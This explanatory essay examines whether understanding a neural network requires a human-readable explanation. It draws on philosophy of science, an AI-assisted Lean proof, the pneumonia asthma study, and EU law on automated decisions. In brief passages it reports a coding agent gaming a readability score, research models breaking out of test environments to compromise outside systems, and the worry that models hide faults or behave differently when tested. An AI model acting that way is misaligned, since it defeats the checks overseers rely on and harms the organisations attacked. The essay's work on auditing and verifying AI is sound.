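Prediction on new inputs is the easiest requirement to test, and it is part of Sharkey and colleagues' definition of success. But a copy of the network would meet this requirement by predicting the original perfectly on every input, and having the copy adds nothing to what we know about the original. Philosophers usually make this point with an oracle, which answers every question correctly but never gives a reason. In 2005 Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks wrote that a perfect oracle would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how a theory arrives at its predictions. The philosopher Chirimuuta (2018) applies their argument to models of the brain in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*.

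Predicting what happens when somebody changes the network is harder. The false account with the square and the square root gives every output correctly, but only the true one predicts what the network does without neuron B. Barez and colleagues therefore have a good reason to ask for interventions. But the copy passes this test too, since one can switch off B in the copy and observe the result. The neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli, whom Chirimuuta cites, imagined a brain model detailed enough to include every ion channel. If running it were the only way to predict behaviour, they would hesitate to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises.

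Another option is to ask whether an analysis helps with a stated task instead of whether it provides understanding. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind take this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They want researchers to pick a task that matters for safety, or a measurable stand-in for one, and to prefer whichever method does it best. By this standard, a linear probe that catches harmful requests is a success even if no one can interpret it.

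Usefulness is still different from understanding. Aspirin was useful to doctors for about seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. A stated task can also turn out to be the wrong one, as with the probe that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's by the punctuation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the older, more ambitious aim of fully understanding how networks work. The case for that aim is strongest where nobody can state the task in advance, because the failure that matters may be one nobody has thought of.

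### Grasping and teaching

De Regt's own criterion, which he developed in a 2017 book, is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see what kind of results it will give without doing the exact calculation. Chirimuuta traces the idea to the physicist Werner Heisenberg and notes that Richard Feynman endorsed it. Someone who knows that the three-neuron network removes the sign can tell that its output never falls below zero, and that doubling the input doubles the output. The copy doesn't meet the criterion because it has to calculate every case.

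A small network trained to imitate a large one is a harder case. It might give roughly the right answer with a hundredth of the computation, so in a sense it gets the consequences without the exact calculation, but it may be just as unreadable as the original. De Regt avoids the problem by defining intelligibility relative to scientists' skills and background knowledge. Mario Krenn and colleagues extended the criterion to machines in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). In their view, an AI system has scientific understanding if it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context.

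They also proposed a test based on teaching. A human student learns a theory from a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, and a referee then questions them separately. If the referee finds their explanations equally good, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Producing good results is not enough. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* quotes Isaac Tamblyn, a scientist from the same study, who had seen AI produce results that were not obvious beforehand but was not sure he had gained a general understanding from it.

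Some people understand a subject but teach it badly, so they can fail this test. Teaching can succeed without an explanation in words, as it did when the four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's example positions. The student doesn't have to be human either, since Schut and colleagues first taught the concepts to another network.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more detailed list, which Beisbart summarises. Suppose we ask why the network returns 6 for −6. According to Hills, someone understands why if they correctly believe the explanation and have six abilities:

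- follow the explanation when somebody else gives it ("B fires for negative numbers, and C doubles B's activation")
- put it in their own words
- work out from it that the output is 6
- work out the output in a similar case, such as −8
- find the explanation, given that the output is 6
- find the right explanation in a case that turned out differently, for example that B is broken if −8 gives 0

Only the first two involve talking to anyone. A program with a correct description of the circuit could do the other four.

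### What a zip file leaves out

A list of the three-neuron network's outputs for every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000 has 2,001 entries. The description "it removes the sign" can replace all of them. Daniel Wilkenfeld based a theory of understanding on this kind of compression in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He argued that people understand something to the extent that they have a shorter description of it from which they can generate useful information.

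Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that a zip file is also shorter than the original document, but it doesn't help anyone understand the document better. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. That is probably true, but it would be circular as a definition of understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, address this question by comparing two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could also make the records much shorter by rewriting them in shorthand. Kepler's laws capture regularities in how planets move, so he could use them to predict where Venus would be next. The shorthand captures regularities in how Brahe wrote, so the stenographer could use it to shorten another book but would know nothing more about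 Venus.

They therefore recommend asking which thing's structure a compression has captured. Even a zip program implicitly predicts its data to some extent, since it works by finding strings that recur, and researchers have used such a program to generate new data. The result was noisy because the program's predictions are shallow. The same question applies to a neuron's label, which may capture the structure of the texts that activate the neuron rather than the structure of the network.

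Queloz and Beckmann use a standard measure from information theory. A model M compresses data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L is a length in bits. L(M) is the cost of stating the model, and L(D|M) is the cost of stating whatever the model doesn't predict. Suppose an observer reports every hour whether it is raining. That takes 24 bits a day, or 720 bits in 30 days. If each day brings exactly one band of rain that lasts six hours and ends by midnight, it is enough to report when the rain starts. There are 19 possible starting hours, so five bits a day will do, or 150 in 30 days. If stating the rule takes 100 bits, the total is 250 bits instead of 720.

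A simpler model can make everything described with it longer. In logic, one can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of a single operator, ↑, which means "not both". Then "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). There is only one operator to learn, but ordinary reasoning becomes very hard to follow. Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for everyday reasoning, though a real discovery for logicians. A list of a network's weights has the same fault. Its vocabulary is little more than multiplication, addition and a rule like ReLU, but the list is enormous.

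By their definition, a system understands a domain if its model of the domain's structure lets it predict and compress the domain's data. Compression is only the "representational shadow" of such a model. The definition doesn't require words or a human, so a machine could understand a network even if no person could read the machine's model.

### Why people want understanding to be simple

If understanding can be complicated, why do people prize simple accounts like Kepler's? Queloz and Beckmann's explanation is that people use the idea of understanding to decide whom to rely on and whom to learn from, which they constantly have to do. They can rarely watch a doctor or a pilot for years first, and even a good record may be misleading. Two students can get the same marks when one has memorised the answers and the other knows the principle, but a single "what if" question may be enough to tell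 them apart in a minute.

An expert who wants to pass this kind of questioning needs an understanding that they can show quickly, which favours a few clear principles. An expert who wants to teach needs one that fits through the narrow channel of conversation. Human memory is also limited, but Queloz and Beckmann think this only rules out models that are overwhelmingly complex. It is the need to earn trust and to teach that pushes people towards accounts as simple as three laws. They express the balance as a quantity to minimise:

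L(future data | M) + λ L(M)

The number λ measures how much simplicity matters. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set it high, and an ethnographer who cares about the details of one culture may set it low. When accuracy is nearly all that counts, Queloz and Beckmann expect "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. They put many neural networks and large climate models in this category.

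This is a conjecture about why people came to value understanding, and Queloz and Beckmann support it with arguments and examples rather than historical or experimental data. Simplicity also has a use that doesn't depend on society. As they acknowledge, a model that is too flexible fits the noise in its data and then fails on new cases. A machine that studied a network with nobody to impress or teach would still have a reason to prefer simpler accounts, though not necessarily ones simple enough for people to understand.

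A readable explanation may be valuable largely because it helps people decide what to trust. If so, people who can establish by other means that an analysis is trustworthy have less need to read it.

### Trusting what nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys raised this problem in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). Scientists used to rely on methods that a person could follow, at least in principle. When computers use methods beyond human abilities, people still have to evaluate the results, a problem Humphreys called the anthropocentric predicament. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person if they don't know all the steps that matter for knowing whether to believe the result, and essentially opaque if human limits mean they never could know them.

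A large language model is essentially opaque to anyone who tries to follow its every step, but not every step has to matter. For example, someone who knows about the five circles in the modular-addition network can ignore most of its individual weights. Opacity also depends on the person. Crook and Kästner note in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that what is opaque to a layperson may not be opaque to an expert.

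Juan Durán and Nico Formanek answered Humphreys in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), arguing that a person can be justified in believing the result of an opaque process if the process is reliable, meaning that it usually gives true results. They call this view computational reliabilism. Scientists can show that a simulation is reliable without following every step. They can test its code, compare its output with measurements, check whether different models agree, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and draw on expert knowledge.

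But a record of success is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases on average, it still has about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 cases in a row right. So 3,000 successes are only moderately good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and only for cases like those tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network known only by its record to an oracle. Users of such a network can have reasons to believe an answer, such as the network's past accuracy, but none based on how it reached that answer.

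Durán and Formanek also set out to justify belief, which is less than understanding. Beisbart separates the two. He says that to understand why something happens, a person must have a correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and be able to draw conclusions from it. He applies this to 32 networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although the researchers had built almost no meteorology into them. Someone who learns from these networks that a storm is coming may have good reason to believe it. They still don't understand why it is coming, because they don't know whether the networks contain an explanation, let alone what it is.

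### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Chirimuuta argues that neuroscience faces a trade-off between prediction and understanding. One of her examples is the software that lets people move a cursor or robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. For almost thirty years, researchers used a method from 1986 called the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in that neuron's preferred direction, and that its firing rate falls with the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions.

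Suppose three neurons have preferred directions of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the person intends to move at 60 degrees. The neurons' firing then differs from its usual rate by cos 60°, cos 60° and cos 180°, or 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If we draw an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, scale each arrow by its neuron's number and add the arrows, the total points at exactly 60 degrees. The method is easy to follow, although researchers now think its assumptions about the neurons are false.

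Later methods predict movements better but are harder to understand. One of them is a neural network from 2012. In the 2021 version of her argument, as quoted by Crook and Kästner, Chirimuuta adds that writing out the network's equations would not help, because they would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old model.

Crook and Kästner accept that an individual model may become harder to understand as it gets more accurate. But they deny that science must lose understanding too, because neuroscientists want to understand the brain, not the model. Neuroscientists can learn more about the brain from a complicated model than from a simple one if they work to interpret it. The population vector algorithm supports this point. It is very easy to understand, but someone who took its assumptions literally would be wrong about the motor cortex.

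In interpretability, the network corresponds to the brain, and the tool for analysing it to the model. A sparse autoencoder is itself a network that nobody fully understands, but researchers have used it to find features they could check. An opaque tool is therefore acceptable if people learn something about the network from it. Chirimuuta's worry still applies if people never learn anything from the most accurate analyses.

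The evidence so far doesn't show that readable explanations must be less accurate, although they are with some tools and on some tasks. The readable probes for harmful intent did worse than the unreadable one, but sparse autoencoders may be the reason, and HingeEBM was both readable and nearly as accurate as the best black box. In astronomy, Kepler's laws were simpler and more predictive than a catalogue of observations, and Newton's laws then covered moons and comets as well.

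### Proofs that few people have read

Mathematicians have argued about unreadable proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, too many to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning to go through all of it, but that nobody could survey this one. Accepting it, he said, therefore meant relying on something like an experiment. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston gave a different reason for the unease. He thought it came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

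Both concerns returned on a much larger scale in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof without a readable paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge does not fully understand the proof himself. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports his warning that his summary of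 Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. These checks are computational reliabilism at its best, and they answer Tymoczko's concern about as well as anyone could.

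The certificate does nothing for Thurston's. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the certificate hardly changed what they believed, and it doesn't reveal any new idea used in the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas.

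Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think this makes such proofs nearly worthless. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution because there is too little human attention to sort the good manuscripts from the bad.

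Their argument about attention is strong, but some unreadable proofs have become readable quickly. One of OpenAI's papers proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an opinion piece, reports that people have cut the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that some leading mathematicians are starting to understand it. The last cut came from golfing, or making code as short as possible. This usually makes code harder to read, so the 76,000-line version may not be easier to understand. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized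 Riemann Hypothesis*, treats readability as a matter of degree and ranks new results by how "digested" they are.

Formal checking also requires people to read the statement being proved. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel, the small program that checks Lean proofs, would reject any proof of this statement, but it can't check whether the statement is what the author meant. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

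Checking the statement can take a lot of work. A recent Lean proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. A safety guarantee for a chatbot would also need a precise statement, and "never does anything harmful" is much harder to define than a finite group.

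A readable version may also describe a different proof from the one the computer checked. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof for its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader who studied the paper carefully could still be wrong about what the computer had checked. An unfaithful explanation of a neural network misleads people in the same way.

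### Four accounts of one network

The modular-addition network is small enough for us to compare several kinds of account of it. The probe in this table reads which half of the first circle the answer lies in, which narrows 113 possible answers to 56 or 57. Transfer means the account still helps with another network or modulus.

| Account | Prediction | Intervention | Transfer | Length | Ease of checking |
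|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lookup table | Every sum | None | None; each network needs a new table | About 87,000 bits | Easy: run all 12,769 sums |
| Probe | One property of the answer | Weak: suggests a direction to change, but not the effect | Poor: needs retraining | One number per activation, plus a constant | Easy: compare with all 12,769 sums |
| Proof of accuracy | A minimum share of correct answers | None; changed weights need a new proof | Partial: the strategy may work again, but a program has to rerun it | Long if it tests every sum, shorter if it uses the mechanism | Easy for a program, once a person has checked the statement |
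| Trigonometric rule | Nearly every sum, and most of the variation in the scores | Good: predicts damage when a circle is missing | Good for other moduli, partial for pizza networks | One formula and five frequencies | Hardest: requires tests inside the network |

The lookup table is the best of the four at prediction and among the easiest to check, yet people would be least inclined to call it understanding. The trigonometric rule's advantage is in intervention, transfer and length. It is also the hardest to check, so an engineer who only wanted to know whether the network adds correctly would be better off with the lookup table.

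A program could fill in every column without a human reader. It can run the sums, remove a circle, test the account on another network, count bits and check a proof. It can also measure usefulness once somebody has chosen the task. An unreadable analysis that did well in every column on a large model would have nearly everything that makes the trigonometric rule valuable.

If understanding came without a human-readable explanation, no person would have learned anything from it. De Regt's criterion requires a human because he defines intelligibility for scientists, but Krenn and colleagues' version does not. Teaching requires a student, who has to be human only if the aim is for people to learn. Hills's first two abilities require a language, which a machine may also have. People are hardest to replace in choosing what to ask. Someone had to decide to point the probe at the first circle, and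 someone has to define a correct answer for a proof of accuracy.

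## When does a person still have to understand?

Whether a person has to understand a model depends on what the understanding is for. An analysis that nobody can read might be enough for a doctor checking a hospital's risk model for mistakes, but it might be useless to a customer who was turned down by a lender's model and wants to know what she can dispute.

### The patients with asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. Several institutions were testing whether machine learning could predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, a network had an 86% chance of assigning a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random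 survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which uses the same kind of formula as a linear probe.

The researchers also tried a less accurate system that learns rules people can read. One of its rules gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients, although asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The rule matched the hospital records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

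Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients came from the same records. If 5% of asthmatic patients died in intensive care and 25% would have died at home, the records would show only the 5% rate. A model that predicted 5% would then do better on the test than one that predicted 25%, which is the figure the doctors need.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, may also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that they were safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight responsible and change it.

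Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on one of the old data sets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 facts each. The model adds up a score for each fact and for ten pairs of facts:

total = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + scores for 10 pairs

A doctor can view each f as a graph. The graph for age, for example, rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. An expert can repair the model by deleting or redrawing the graph for asthma. The model ranked patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about two percentage points on the same data, so making the model readable reduced accuracy very little here.

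The graphs also showed patterns the earlier team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. According to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the networks of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew, because the rule-based system that had exposed the asthma error had no rules about either.

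### Finding the error without reading the model

A program could have found the asthma pattern in the neural networks without a readable explanation of how they worked. It would switch the asthma entry in each patient's record and measure how much the prediction changed. Testing all 46 facts this way takes 46 comparisons, and testing every pair takes 1,035. The method suits this case because every input is a named fact. A chatbot's input is a string of tokens, so there is no such list of facts to test.

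Recognising the result as an error also requires knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the 1990s, a doctor had to supply that knowledge. Today a language model could compare each result with the medical literature and flag the ones that disagree. It would probably catch the asthma error. It might miss a subtler pattern that the literature doesn't cover, but a doctor looking at a graph might miss it too.

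Some philosophers think the demand for interpretability confuses a means with an end. People say they need to understand a model so that it won't fail or discriminate, but they can often check for failures and discrimination directly. An auditor who suspects a lender's model of treating women unfairly can look at applicants who would repay their loans. If the model accepts 90% of the men among them and 70% of the women, the auditor has found a problem without examining the model's weights.

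This works well for discrimination because the auditor knows which groups to compare. In the pneumonia study, the direct check would have been a trial that kept some asthmatic patients at home, which no hospital could ethically run. Caruana and colleagues note that researchers usually can't alter or randomise patients' care just to get better data. By reading the model, the team got a warning they could otherwise have got only by putting patients at risk.

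### Seeing the model and missing its mistake

Businesses also like models they can read. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an insurance company that chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff could relate to the rules. But a readable model doesn't necessarily help its users notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 people.

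In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a model that added up weighted facts about each apartment, and a fifth group had no model. For two of the four groups, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. For the other two, it used eight facts. In each pair, one group could see the weights and the other saw a black box. All four groups saw the same predictions, so only the way the researchers presented the model could make a difference between them.

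After practising on ten apartments, participants who had a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so its predictions for both were much too high.

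People who saw the two-fact model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who could not. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. On the apartment with two bathrooms, the groups departed from the model's prediction by similar amounts. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave nearly the same results.

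The weights may have given participants too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then became better at correcting it. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who saw a line of text warning them that an apartment was unusual.

A program could produce such a warning without explaining anything about the model, since it only has to detect that few apartments have more bathrooms than bedrooms. A warning with no explanation can therefore help with this task even when a readable model does not.

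In the pneumonia case, experts examined the model before anyone used it, whereas laypeople in the experiment saw the weights while pricing one apartment after another. *The Allure of Simplicity*, by Grote, separates two purposes in medicine that roughly correspond to these situations: making sure that a model works on new patients, and helping doctors and machines reach good decisions together. The evidence that readability helps is stronger for the first purpose. An estate agent who inspected the apartment model in advance might well have objected to $350,000 per bathroom.

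### What the law requires

An Austrian woman, called CK in court documents, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to a court in Vienna, the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her, including a score, showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

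Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Under EU data protection law, the person affected can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company must meet it even if its model is complicated.

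The judges reasoned that people have a right to contest such decisions and can't exercise it properly if they don't understand the reasons. An analysis they can't understand is therefore not enough here, however accurate it is. *Why We Care About Understanding*, discussed in the previous section, attributes the preference for simple explanations partly to the need to earn trust. In this case, the law also requires the explanation to be simple.

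But the law does not require anyone to understand the whole model. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it may be enough to tell a customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A program can find that out by trying different values.

An explanation of this kind can be true and still mislead. Suppose a lender gives every applicant 300 points, adds 40 for each year at their current address and 80 if they are a man, and accepts anyone with at least 400. A woman who has lived at her address for one year gets 340 points. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have been accepted after two and a half years there, without telling her that a man with the same record would have got 420 points. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that the customer must be able to understand which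 of her data the company used and how. The lender's explanation would not meet that requirement.

A customer also can't easily tell whether an explanation is faithful. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, writes that explanations of deep networks are often readable but don't match how the network computes its predictions. The words "actually applied" rule out such explanations, but CK had reason to doubt hers only because it contradicted the refusal. A company that claims the details are a trade secret must now give them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Someone outside the company can then compare the explanation with the calculation.

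*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the demand for explanations to the human practice of justifying decisions. On this view, people who use an AI system must be able to explain the decisions they base on it, though we do not yet expect the system to explain its reasoning. More accurate scores would not remove that obligation, and CK would have been entitled to argue with her assessment even if it had been right.

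### Deciding what to check

A lender wants to predict whether a customer will pay, which it can define fairly precisely. A developer who wants a proof that a chatbot is never harmful, or an alarm for when it is, first has to define "harmful", which is harder. A nurse may ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous in order to protect a patient, and someone else may ask the same question in the same words in order to hurt one, so the text alone can't distinguish the two requests.

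A developer can make "harmful" checkable by training a probe on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The word then means whatever separates the two sets, which may be something irrelevant, like the punctuation by which one probe learned to recognise ChatGPT. The developer could instead write a rule, for example that the chatbot must never state a quantity of certain drugs. A program can easily check this, but the rule would keep the nurse from getting an answer, and the chatbot could get around it by writing "a whole packet". The developer could also use another network to classify the chatbot's answers, but then even a perfect proof would show only that the chatbot never writes anything the other network classifies as harmful.

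AI systems could do much of this work. A language model can draft definitions and search for messages on which they differ. If two definitions differ on one message in 10,000, a person can choose between them by reading only those messages, without knowing anything about the network. The language model might even predict that choice correctly most of the time. But no analysis of the chatbot can establish what people should want from it, so someone has to decide that or at least accept the language model's suggestion.

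The pneumonia study shows how much can depend on this decision. The researchers asked the models for each patient's chance of dying, and trained them on what had happened in hospital. The two quantities below sound alike:

- the chance that this patient dies with the care such patients usually receive
- the chance that this patient dies if we send them home

The models learned the first when the doctors needed the second. Even if someone had proved that a model's predictions matched the records, the model would still have endangered asthmatic patients. To see the mistake, a person would have had to understand the difference between these two lines, but not the network. An AI system that knew how hospitals treat asthma could have pointed out the mistake, but the doctors would still have had to confirm which of the two they meant.

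Letting a system choose how it is measured is riskier. The coding agent described earlier raised its score by writing test answers into its models' printouts, which didn't make the models more readable. A hidden test exposed this, but there might have been no such test if the agent had also been free to define "readable".

### Checking the analyst

Once people have decided what to check, an AI system could examine the model and report that it passes. Interpreter agents still make many mistakes, so a person needs a way to check the report, and how they can do that depends on what comes with it.

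A proof requires the least trust. Suppose a machine outputs the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Finding the factors takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and confirm the claim without trusting the machine. Lean's kernel checks much longer proofs, though a person still has to read the statement it checked. Nobody can yet produce a useful proof of this kind for a large language model.

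Scoring the analyst on known cases is easier. Researchers could plant a fault in each of 50 models and count how many the analyst finds. If it finds 45, its true success rate on such faults is probably between 79% and 96%. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 new models have a serious fault, and the analyst catches nine of them but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound models. It would pass about 941 models, including one with a fault. A pass would therefore reduce the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.1%, even if nobody could follow the analysis.

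That calculation assumes that real faults resemble the planted ones, and that the analyst works the same way when nobody is testing it. A second analyst helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two analysts each miss a tenth of all faults and their errors are independent, both will miss only one fault in a hundred, but two copies of the same model may miss the same tenth.

Readers have to take a report on trust if it has neither a proof nor a score, however readable it is. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what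 happened.

CK was in a similar position until a court could demand the data. An outside inspector with access to a model could rerun a random sample of an analyst's experiments. If the analyst had invented 5% of its results, rerunning 60 of them would expose at least one invented result about 95% of the time. The inspector would only need to compare the results, not understand the network. This check would not catch a wrong conclusion drawn from true data.

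### Learning from the model itself

A model might be able to help the people who have to understand it, such as the doctors in the pneumonia study. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models should actively teach their users to understand them. Unlike a label on a neuron, which is the same for every reader, a conversation could reveal what a user already believes and be adapted to it. A doctor might ask why a patient with asthma counts as low-risk, learn that similar patients usually survived, and then find the error by asking what treatment those patients had received.

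The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero could test what they had learned by solving new chess positions, but a chatbot's account of itself is harder to test. The chatbot may be wrong about how it works, or it could hide a fault while teaching its users everything else about itself.

A lesson can also leave people feeling that they understand more than they do. Users could be asked to predict the model's behaviour before and after the lesson as a check, but in the apartment experiment, the people who predicted the model best were no better at catching its mistakes. A harder and more useful test would be to plant errors in a model, let it teach its users, and count how many they find.
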